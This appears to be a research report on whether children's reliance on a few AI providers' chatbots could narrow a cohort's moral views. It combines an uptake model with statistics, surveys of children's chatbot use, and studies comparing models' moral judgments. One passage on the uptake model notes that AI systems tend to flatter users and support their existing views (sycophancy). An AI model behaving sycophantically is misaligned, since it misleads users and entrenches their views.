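# Shared AI tutors and the range of moral views in a generation

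## The claim and a simple model of it

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, and many children now use them for schoolwork and for advice about their own lives. Each system runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to produce plausible continuations of what a user types. There are many such apps, but a handful of companies make most of the models they run on. In this report, a provider is a company that makes the underlying model, and an AI tutor is any conversational system that a child uses for learning.

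Parents, teachers and clergy have always given children moral advice, but no one of them ever advised a large part of a cohort (the people born in the same few years, who meet the same schools and technologies at the same ages). A single AI provider can, which raises the worry that a cohort brought up with AI tutors would have more uniform moral outlooks than earlier ones. A moral outlook is a person's judgments of right and wrong and the values they give as reasons for those judgments. The harm would come later, when people have to work out what humanity should value in the long run.

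The worry is really a chain of five claims:

1. A few providers supply most of the AI systems that children consult.
2. Those systems give similar moral advice.
3. Children take up some of the advice, so that their own judgments move towards it.
4. The movement lasts into adulthood, in spite of family, friends and later experience.
5. A cohort whose members think more alike reasons worse, as a group, about what to value.

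No study has yet followed a cohort of children through every step of this argument, so the evidence for each step comes from different people in different settings. The argument fails if any step is false. The claim about collective reasoning is a different kind of step, because someone could accept everything before it and still see no problem. If a whole generation came to agree that slavery is wrong, its range of moral views would narrow, but few people would regret that. Convergence is a problem only if it removes views that somebody would later have needed, for instance during the "long reflection", a period proposed by some philosophers in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what it values before making irreversible choices.

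### Where the worry comes from

Much of the claim is older than computers. In the eighteenth century, the English author John Brown recommended uniform state education on the Spartan model. The scientist and minister Joseph Priestley replied, in a passage that Smith quotes in *Critics of State Education Part 1*, that one method of education "would only produce one kind of men". He added that Sparta had gone nearly a thousand years without a single poet, orator, historian or artist. John Stuart Mill made the same objection to state schooling in *On Liberty* (1859). In the United States, Oregon tried to send nearly all children between eight and sixteen to public schools. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), holding that American liberty excludes "any general power of the State to standardize its children".

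These critics were thinking of a government that wanted its citizens to be alike. With AI tutors, uniformity could arise without the provider wanting it, because millions of families separately chose the most useful product.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which many decision-makers, such as employers or lenders, all rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) extends the term to reliance on similar models or similar data, which fits children whose apps have different names but are largely alike. Researchers disagree about how much harm monoculture does. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing a more accurate algorithm can still make decisions worse overall, while Hedden and Raghavan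 (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less problematic than its critics have supposed.

The similar-sounding term "generative monoculture" has a different meaning. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) explains it as the tendency of a model's outputs to be less varied than the text it learned from. Two models could each be narrow in this way and still disagree with each other, so children who used different models would hear different things.

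Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the worry in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that models reproduce the most common patterns in their training text, which over-represents dominant languages and ideologies, and that later training removes still more of the minority material. Users then absorb the models' wording and framing, and sometimes the opinions. What those users write goes into the training of the next models, so the cycle repeats. The article covers language, perspective and reasoning as parts of one process.

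The article by Sourati and colleagues is an opinion piece that reports no new experiment. Its evidence comes from earlier studies, most of them about adults or about models with no user involved. They list the lack of longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, among the open questions, and they grant that too much diversity makes coordination harder. In one passage they single out younger users as a special concern, but their reason is that models do most damage to creativity when people use them early in coming up with ideas, which concerns the stage of the task rather than the user's age.

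They answer the objection that schools and books also make people alike by arguing that a pupil who learns a method has to take it in and apply it, and alters it along the way, whereas a language model supplies the finished reasoning. This is plausible for essays but less clear for moral advice, since a grandmother or a priest can also hand over a finished verdict. Their point about scale is stronger, because a few models now generate text for hundreds of millions of people. Sourati also describes how AI could influence people who don't use it. He told Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article from his university, that a person surrounded by people who think and speak in a certain way would feel pressure to conform. A child who never uses a chatbot could feel that pressure from classmates who do.

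*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) gives a serious reason not to read too much into this literature. Burtch examined 61,565 public submissions to 285 programming competitions between 2019 and mid-2026, measuring how similar they were in the literal text of the code and in their approach to the problem. After ChatGPT appeared, the text grew more alike but the approaches did not. In May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a "random seed" (an arbitrary starting number) used 42 at least once. That number is an old programmers' joke that AI assistants seem to have spread. Burtch's explanation is that people leave to the AI whatever they do not care to specify, and those parts converge.

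Programmers competing for a prize have strong reasons to differ, so the result may not apply to a teenager with a problem, but the explanation applies quite well. The moral worry arises when a child asks whether they owe an apology, because they are handing over the judgment, but not when they ask only how to word one.

### Average, spread and variety

Suppose researchers ask a cohort how strong a duty people have to help strangers abroad, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (as strong as the duty to one's own family). The average answer is 50, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, is 20 points. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average of the squared distances between each answer and 50.

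Now suppose every member of the next cohort answers ten points higher. The average rises to 60, but the spread is still 20, so the range of views has not narrowed. The spread can also fall to 10 while the average stays at 50, and a report of averages alone would miss that change. Much research on AI and opinion concerns the average. For example, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates an AI system that alters some of the opinions people express to one another, and tracks how far the long-run average moves in the direction of the system's bias. Such a shift may matter a great deal, but it is not evidence of narrowing.

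Spread also has a weakness, because it can be high when people hold few distinct views. If half a cohort answers 0 and the other half 100, the standard deviation is 50, the highest the scale allows, but the cohort holds only two views. If its members divide equally among 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, they hold five views, but the standard deviation is lower, about 35. Entropy is high when people hold many positions about equally often and low when a few positions dominate. It is the sum, over all positions, of the share *p* of people who hold a position times the logarithm of 1/*p*. With logarithms to base 2, the polarized cohort has an entropy of 1 and the five-way cohort about 2.3.

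Entropy also works for answers that have no scale, which matters here because moral outlooks include reasons. Suppose everyone in a cohort condemns lying, but they split equally among four reasons: God forbids it, it harms people, it breaks trust, and a decent person would not do it. The entropy of their reasons is 2. If 70% came to cite harm and 10% each of the others, it would fall to about 1.4, but a survey that asked only for verdicts would show no change because everyone would still condemn lying.

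It also matters how much of the variation is within groups and how much is between them. Total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between the groups' averages. Suppose a cohort is made up of two communities of equal size, whose averages on the question about strangers are 35 and 65. Of the cohort's total variance of 400 (the square of 20), 225 is between the communities and 175 is within them. A technology could reduce the differences between communities while exposing each child to more views than the neighbours hold, or it could leave the communities as far apart as before and make the members of each more alike. A single figure for the whole cohort does not show which of these has happened.

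### The uptake model

A child starts with view *x*, hears advice *m*, and ends at

(1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*

where *w* is uptake, the share of the distance between the child's view and the AI's view that the child moves after the advice. With *w* = 0.2 and advice at 50, a child at 90 ends at 82 and a child at 30 ends at 34. They began 60 points apart and finish 48 apart.

If everyone hears the same advice, every such gap is multiplied by (1 − *w*), and so is the standard deviation, which falls from 20 to 16. Advice at 80 would raise the average from 50 to 56 and advice at 50 would leave it unchanged, but the standard deviation would fall to 16 in both cases. So moderate advice, which seems the least intrusive kind, narrows a cohort's range of views as much as radical advice does.

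When the spread of answers falls by a fifth, from 20 to 16, the number of people with rare views falls by much more. If answers follow a bell curve around 50, about 23 people in a thousand start out above 90. With a spread of 16 and the same average, about 6 do, a drop of nearly three quarters.

Having a few providers whose advice differs somewhat does little to preserve the spread of views. Suppose their advice differs by a standard deviation of 10 and children are assigned to them at random. The children's own views now contribute a variance of 16² = 256. The providers' differences are multiplied by *w*, so they contribute (0.2 × 10)² = 4. The total variance is 260, which gives a spread of about 16.1. To keep the spread at 20, providers would have to differ by a standard deviation of 60, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The spread would narrow less if families chose providers that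 already suited them. In the extreme case, where children's views and providers' advice are perfectly correlated, it falls only to 18.

Whether the advice leans towards the child's own view matters more. If the advice lies halfway between the child's view and the common one, the child moves only half as far, and the spread again falls only to 18. AI systems tend to flatter users and support what they already think, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Complete sycophancy would preserve the range of views, leaving the spread at 20, and advice that went further than the child in the child's own direction would widen it.

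A personal assistant that protects each person's existing view can also make that view harder to revise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models assistants that learn their users' past values and pull the users back towards them. The pull has the same form as uptake, except that *m* is now a running average of the person's past views. The paper's concern is lock-in, where values become so entrenched that people can hardly revise them. In its formula for a single user in a steadily changing world, the assistant doubles how far the user's values lag behind events at the default settings. This result comes from the model's assumptions, not from observations of people, but it shows that a cohort could keep its full range of views and still lose some of its ability to change them.

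Children ask for advice more than once. If the formula is applied ten times with the same advice and *w* = 0.2, the spread falls from 20 to about 2. Few people would believe that result, and older models of opinion explain what went wrong. In the DeGroot model of 1974, people keep averaging their views with their neighbours' until, under mild conditions, they all agree. In the later Friedkin-Johnsen model, which the overview *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes, each person also has a fixed innate opinion, so disagreement can persist indefinitely.

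*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, each writer has a preferred style and conforms to a shared AI model's style to a degree λ. With repeated use, the gap between any two writers settles at (1 − λ) times the gap between their preferred styles, the same factor as for a single round of uptake. Personalized models shrink the gaps less. With λ = 0.2, and half of each model's new input coming from its own user, a spread of 20 would settle at about 17.8, close to the halfway case above. The paper is about language, not morals, and offers theorems and simulations but no measurements of real writers. Still, it suggests that *w* is best read as the total lasting pull of years of advice, not the effect of one conversation.

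Theoretical work disagrees on whether diversity falls when a shared model learns from its users' writing. Thejaswi and colleagues find that the common style shifts but, if everyone conforms to the same degree, the gaps between writers stay the same. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports simulations in which feedback between people and models does reduce the diversity of knowledge and values, and names excessive trust in the model as a second cause. It also finds partial support in logs of real conversations, where the diversity of concepts fell around the release of new model versions. Much depends on how firmly people hold their own positions. Thejaswi and colleagues assume that writers keep their preferred style whatever the model produces. It is far from obvious how firmly a ten-year-old holds a moral view, so estimates of *w* from adults may be too low for children.

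Other factors would reduce the narrowing. If half of the lasting pull fades by adulthood, *w* is 0.1 and the spread ends at 18. If *w* stays at 0.2 for those who consult an AI system on moral questions, but half the cohort never does, and the advice matches the cohort's average view, the spread ends at about 18.1.

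## Which AI systems children use, how much and for what

Children in the UK are now more likely than adults to use an AI chatbot. The communications regulator, Ofcom, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September 2026. Of those who go online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), a summary by the Irish online-safety organisation Children of the Digital Age. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts the figure for adults at about two thirds. The 81% may not include children under 11, because Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives its age range as 11 to 17.

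Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, surveyed 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17 in the United States. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of nine-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, as had 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

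The fullest account of what children do with these systems is *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for the country's online safety regulator. It distinguishes AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies market as tools, from AI companions such as Character.AI, which they market as sources of friendship or emotional support. About 78% of the children had used an assistant and 8% a companion. The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children* adds that 87% of the teenagers had used an assistant, compared with 64% of the younger children.

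Parents often don't know how much their children use AI. A YouGov survey in France found that 40% of children aged 11 and 12 used general-purpose AI tools every week, but only 26% of their parents realised it, according to The News International's *French parents underestimate children's AI use, survey finds* (2026).

Three more reports cover how often children use chatbots. A Bengali-language article by the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24.com (2026) gives more figures from the Ofcom survey. Ben's Bites' *A survey of 1,458 US teens* lists the main results of an autumn 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* compares nearly 2,850 adolescents in those countries. The table gives every figure as a share of all the children surveyed, converting those that the sources give as shares of users.

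| Children | Any use | At least weekly | Daily | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 8–17, online | 81% in six months | about 66% | about 28% | bdnews24.com |
| US, 9–12 | nearly half, ever | 26% | – | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| US, 13–17 | 77%, ever | 47% | – | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| US, 13–17 | 64% | – | 28% | Ben's Bites |
| US, 13–17 | – | – | 36% | Digital Wellness Lab |
| Australia, 10–17 | 78%, ever | about 38% | 16% | Herbert and colleagues |
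| France, 11–12 | – | 40% | – | The News International |
| France, 13–17 | – | – | 20% | Digital Wellness Lab |
| Brazil, 13–17 | – | – | 46% | Digital Wellness Lab |

These numbers are only roughly comparable because they depend heavily on the question asked. In June 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) reported that 86% of American 9- to 17-year-olds use AI. Its October figure for the same ages was 65%, but that survey asked about use in their free time. Some children may also use AI without counting it. Companies build AI tools into products that teenagers already have, such as Google Search, according to the full June report (Common Sense Media, 2026).

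Children who use AI daily also don't necessarily use it for long. American children who had used AI on the day before the October survey averaged about an hour, whether they were nine or seventeen. By comparison, a typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment. Few young people seem attached to AI. Only 11% of the teenagers who use it enjoy it "a lot", and 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that many treat it as they would a search engine. An hour is still far longer than most children spend each day discussing right and wrong with anyone, but they spend most of that hour using AI for other things.

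### Homework, company and advice

Children in Britain and the US use chatbots mainly for schoolwork and looking things up. Of the British children who use chatbots, 53% use them for schoolwork and 54% to ask questions or learn about their interests. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of US teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork, 47% for fun and about one in five to get news.

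Personal uses are harder to measure. Only 9% of the British users said they wanted company or someone to talk to, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers had got emotional support from a chatbot. These questions probably miss much of what matters here, such as a boy asking whether he should report a friend for cheating. As *Children of the Digital Age* remarks, a child who asks for advice may not think of it as companionship.

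The figures are higher when researchers ask about advice directly. Of the Australian children who had used an assistant or companion, 33% had sought advice about what to do in a situation, and 22% had talked about their feelings or challenges. Half of those who had used assistants had used them for personal or social purposes, so most of this use happens in products sold as general tools. In Gallup's survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Many of those people were adults, and "advice" can cover anything from exam revision to how to treat other people.

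The Australian question about what to do in a situation comes closest to moral advice. It is also broad, since asking what to wear to a party would count, and it covers whether a child has ever sought such advice, not how often. Children who had used either kind of system made up about 80% of the sample, so roughly 26% of all the children had asked for advice of this sort. If all of them regularly took moral advice from AI, with an uptake of 0.2, and the advice matched the cohort's average view, the standard deviation of the cohort's views in the uptake model would fall only from 20 to about 19. At present levels of advice-seeking, direct advice alone therefore could not narrow a cohort's views very much unless uptake were far higher than 0.2.

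Children can also get moral reasoning from a chatbot without directly asking for it. A pupil who asks for help with an essay on whether the bombing of Hiroshima was justified receives it, but the surveys count that as homework. Role-play is another route. bdnews24.com reports that just over a third of British 13- to 17-year-olds had role-played with a chatbot, which included asking it to behave like a person and make decisions.

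For most young people, AI is an addition to human confidants. Ipsos BVA polled 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, and about 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with one. More found it easy to talk to friends (68%) or parents (61%), and fewer to psychologists (37%), according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). A teenager who has no one else to ask may give a chatbot's answer more weight than these averages suggest.

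### A parent or ChatGPT

An experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden made children choose between AI and one of their own parents, whereas surveys record what children say they do. Kim Astor and Gustaf Gredebäck of the university's psychology department published it with the independent researchers Katja Kallin and Adam Ström in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes how it worked.

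In one study, children aged six and eight each got 21 questions. For each question, the child could ask either a parent, who was in a nearby room and reachable by smartphone, or ChatGPT, which spoke through an iPad in a lively synthetic voice. Only the source the child picked answered. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

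Some of the questions were about interpreting other people, such as what a glance or a silence means, what mood someone is in, or why someone did something. One was about what it means if a person keeps looking at you without speaking. The children chose ChatGPT more often than they chose their parent for these questions.

Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman write in *Children's Trust in Technology* (Joan Ganz Cooney Center, 2026) that seven-year-olds already say they prefer a smart device to parents, teachers and friends as a source of facts. One might still expect children to prefer their parents for questions about people, since parents know the child and usually the people involved. Most earlier experiments could not test this because they used older smart speakers with scripted replies and compared them with adults the child had never met.

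The study's design limits what can be concluded from it. The parent was only a voice on the phone, without most of what makes a parent easy to ask, such as being in the room and noticing that something is wrong. Talking to ChatGPT may also have been more of a novelty than phoning a parent, and a child who has had it at home for two years might choose differently. The researchers supplied the questions rather than drawing them from quarrels the children were actually having. A child's choice of source also doesn't show that the child believed what it said.

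Working out what a silence means is closely related to deciding what one ought to do, though not the same, since whether a classmate deserves forgiveness often depends on whether he meant to do harm. If children of six already ask a chatbot about motives, they could easily go on to ask it moral questions. The experiment makes it plausible that today's low rates of advice-seeking will rise, but it gives no estimate of uptake, and the evidence on that comes mostly from adults.

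### Many products, few providers

Children use ChatGPT far more than any other AI system. In the Pew survey, 59% of American teenagers used it, 23% used Google's Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Microsoft's Copilot and 9% Character.AI. Pew polled them between 25 September and 9 October 2025, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, so these shares are more than a year old. Since then, Character.AI has closed its open-ended chats to under-18s. ChatGPT's lead was larger in the Australian survey from February and March 2026, in which 70% of children had used ChatGPT, 20% Gemini, 20% Copilot and 5% Character.AI.

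Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share and add up the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

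Pew's percentages add up to 125 because many teenagers use more than one product. Dividing each by 125 gives ChatGPT a share of 47%, Gemini 18%, Meta AI 16%, Copilot 11% and Character.ai 7%. The index is then about 3,000, the same as for 3.3 products of equal size. But Copilot has long relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Counting Copilot and ChatGPT as one provider raises the index to about 4,060, the same as for 2.5 providers of equal size.

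The same calculation for Australia, including the small companion apps Anima AI and Chai, gives about 4,050 by product and 6,030 by provider, the latter equivalent to 1.7 equal-sized providers. Including less popular assistants would lower both figures a little. More importantly, the index gives a child who tried Gemini once the same weight as one who talks to ChatGPT every night, so real concentration is higher if heavy users mostly stay with the leader. However, these surveys largely miss the AI answers that Google now shows above its search results, and counting those would bring Google's share closer to OpenAI's.

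Several apps and toys sold under their own names run on models from the same few companies, so they add less variety than they seem to. Khan Academy, a US education nonprofit, launched its tutor Khanmigo in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the language app Duolingo used the same model for conversation features it released the same month. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, also began on OpenAI's technology and later added Google's. Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o when American consumer advocates tested it in late 2025. Mattel, which makes Barbie, announced a partnership with OpenAI the same year. Any of these companies can change its supplier without the child noticing, so a list like this dates quickly. Each can also instruct the model to behave differently, for example by avoiding certain subjects, so a child may get somewhat different advice from a toy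 than from ChatGPT even if both use the same model.

The first claim in the chain, that a few providers supply most of the systems children consult, is therefore well supported for the United States and Australia. It is less well supported for the world as a whole, because none of these product shares covers China, where children mostly use domestic models, or most of Africa and South Asia. Whether two or three providers amount to one adviser also depends on how similar their moral advice is.

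### What schools provide and what pupils use

Schools can concentrate use further, because one contract covers many children. Google has an advantage in the United States, where many students already work on its Chromebook laptops and hand in assignments through Google Classroom. In 2025 it began letting school administrators turn on its Gemini app for students of all ages. Miami-Dade County in Florida, one of the country's largest school districts, began giving Gemini to more than 100,000 high school students that year.

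Some governments have signed national agreements with AI companies. Estonia announced in February 2025 that it would give its tenth- and eleventh-graders ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education. Greece agreed that September to pilot it in secondary schools. In December 2025 El Salvador and Elon Musk's company xAI announced that xAI's model, Grok, would reach more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. If countries chose different providers, children's moral views might become more alike within each country but still differ between countries. But so far Estonia and Greece have both chosen OpenAI, the provider that teenagers elsewhere already prefer.

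Estimates of a cohort's exposure to AI tutors are probably much too high if they are based on announced pupil numbers or school licences. Long before chatbots, schools were buying learning software that most pupils barely used. In 2024 the education writer Laurence Holt called this "the 5 percent problem", because in studies of popular online maths programs only around 5% of pupils had used them as much as the makers recommended. Those programs set exercises and did not hold conversations, so the figure may not apply exactly to AI tutors. But a conversational tutor requires more of a pupil, who has to admit to being stuck and then think of a question.

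Pupils who rarely use the official tutor may still use AI heavily. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (August 2026) reported that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork. According to the full report (Common Sense Media, 2026), that figure covers work in class and at home. It does not separate tools that a school provides from those a pupil picks. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reported that nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before asking a trusted adult.

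The use that children choose probably matters more for their moral outlooks than the use schools assign. Loyalty and blame rarely come up with a tutor that a school sets up for algebra, and a teacher may be able to see the conversation. On their own phones, children can turn to ChatGPT late at night after a quarrel. But school and personal use can overlap. *Children of the Digital Age* gives the example of a school that approves a chatbot for vocabulary practice when the same account allows personal conversations at home. A school contract could therefore have more influence on which provider a child confides in than the chatbot's use in lessons would suggest.

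### One curriculum, many teachers

Mass schooling also had central texts, but many different teachers interpreted them. England has had a national curriculum since 1988 and several hundred thousand teachers. A child meets dozens of them, who may include a socialist and a devout Catholic. On the concentration index, 450,000 equally influential teachers would score about 0.02, compared with several thousand for AI.

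Under the uptake model, this variety among teachers would not by itself have kept children's views varied. Suppose each child hears 30 teachers drawn at random from the whole country, whose views differ as much as the children's do, and moves a fifth of the way towards their average. That average is nearly the same for every child, so the spread of the children's views still falls from 20 to about 16, as it would with a single AI adviser.

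Much more of the range of views survives if teachers differ from place to place. Suppose that, in the cohort with two communities whose averages are 35 and 65, teachers in each community share the local average. Children then become more like their neighbours, but the communities stay equally far apart, and the spread for the whole cohort falls only to about 18.4. Church schools, village schools and teachers who grew up nearby all have this effect to some extent. An AI system that gives the same advice in both communities would also shrink the gap between them.

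## How similar the moral advice of different models is

Two or three providers could still give a cohort varied advice if each model drew on as wide a range of values as a crowd of people does, or if the providers' models disagreed with one another. Researchers have looked for both kinds of variety, mostly by giving models the same written dilemmas. The better studies also gave those dilemmas to people.

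### One model compared with many people

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Models are trained on Reddit and might have memorised the threads, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each post in neutral language. They kept a retelling only if the same model failed three times to identify its source. That left 1,618 dilemmas, about 7% of the posts, with 51,776 human judgments. Ten models from six families (GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen) then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

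If 60% of commenters think a man was right to skip his brother's wedding, and a model approves every time it answers, the gap between them is 40 percentage points. Across all dilemmas, the gap averaged 25 points for the GPT models, which did best, and 28 for the Claude models. It was small where nearly all commenters agreed, but for the GPT models it reached about 34 points where commenters were evenly split. On those dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time they answered, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

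In this forum, "acceptable" means siding with the person who wrote the post, so the uniformity is less worrying than it looks. If two girls fall out and ChatGPT tells each of them that she did nothing wrong, they have heard the same verdict but disagree as much as before.

The models' reasons differed from people's more than their verdicts did. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation, and sorted them into 60 groups. They then compared the ten values that models mentioned most with the ten that people mentioned most. The top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Nine values were on both lists, so the models mostly used values that are also common among people and mentioned the rest much less often. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

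The difference between models and people is smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, average entropy was 0.46 for the models and 0.57 for people. If 1 means an even spread over all 60 values, this is equivalent to between six and seven equally common values per dilemma for the models and about ten for people. The much larger difference in the overall totals suggests that people change the values they cite from one dilemma to the next more than models do.

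For a cohort, the right comparison is between a model and a crowd, though this may seem unfair because nobody expects one aunt to mention as many values as 32 strangers. Children who all ask the same model hear repeated samples from one source instead of the different values they would hear from their own aunts.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, studied a task closer to schoolwork, stating the moral of a story. They used software to translate plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into the languages of all 14 countries. For each story in each language, three people wrote down the moral, which gave 588 morals in total. The researchers told the models to answer as a native speaker from the reader's country would, which should have made their answers more varied.

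To measure similarity, Wu and Piper used software that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. Pairs of sentences with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated pairs score close to 0. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave morals that were considerably more alike across languages than people's. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Two of the five smaller models that Wu and Piper tested varied more than people did, but their morals also matched people's poorly, so the researchers attributed the extra variation to low quality.

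The way Wu and Piper filtered the human answers could have exaggerated the difference. They worried that some of their paid participants were using AI, so they replaced the roughly 12% of human morals that looked too much like the models'. However, when they put the discarded morals back, the direction and statistical significance of the results stayed the same.

Very little of the human variety in this study was cultural. Morals written by speakers of different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only about 0.01. The variety missing from the models' morals was therefore mainly ordinary disagreement between individual readers, which a provider could not restore just by making a version for each country.

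### Where providers differ

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six providers to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). One describes a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and another describes an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The descriptions come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with ratings from a national sample of Americans, which were published in 2015.

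Models from the same provider tended to make similar judgments, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. But for almost every provider, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones, and in the same direction, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority. The models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average than the most capable ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

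Kirgis compared the models only with the average person, so his results are evidence that the models lean the same way, but not that their advice falls outside the normal range of opinion. Many Americans also think disloyalty to an employer is a small matter. The newest models he tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025.

Averages over many questions can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two wrongs was worse. When the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models had almost the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst kind of wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment had put the same two at the top and bottom. But none of the four models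 gave its average ranking in any single set of questions. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the two wrongs changed a model's ranking or whether it had a consistent one.

A child gets individual answers from a model, not its average answer, so two children who describe the same quarrel in a different order might get different advice from the same model. These differences, like random differences between providers, would preserve little of the spread of views. The instability may also be worse in artificial choices between two unrelated wrongs, and Wasson and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering.

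Models answered everyday dilemmas more consistently. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, each with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between the options, and about 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order. In every forum, all three models preferred options that stood for exploration and growth to those that stood for benevolence and connection. The study compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would have chosen differently. Still, a teenager deciding whether to practise the violin or spend the evening with a lonely friend might get the same advice from an American model as from a Chinese one.

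The best evidence that providers differ comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. A Claude model then scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it).

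At least two of the twelve models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of some 300,000 scenarios, and most of the twelve diverged widely in more than 70,000. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

The finding that models disagree on a quarter of the scenarios can't be applied to moral questions in general, because Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to produce disagreement and wrote extra versions in which the user already leans heavily to one side. Many of the requests also test how far a model will go along with a user rather than what it would advise. One model might write the shoplifting story as asked and another might add a lesson, but both would presumably tell a child not to steal.

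Recent models agree much more often on plain yes-or-no verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. All five gave the same verdict on 79 of them. Madur describes agreement on the other 21 as close to chance, but this is partly because those scenarios were selected for having at least one dissenting model. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed on these scenarios, which implies that only one model dissented in about 15 of them. At least four of the five models therefore agreed on roughly 94 of the 100 scenarios.

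The disputed scenarios were mostly ones that moral philosophers also argue about, such as whether it is wrong to break a taboo when nobody is harmed. A range of views is most valuable on such questions, so the disagreement matters more than its frequency suggests. But it might not last, because when Madur turned on the models' reasoning modes, the number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7, though the statistical evidence for the rise is weak. The study also includes no human answers, so we can't tell whether five people would have agreed less.

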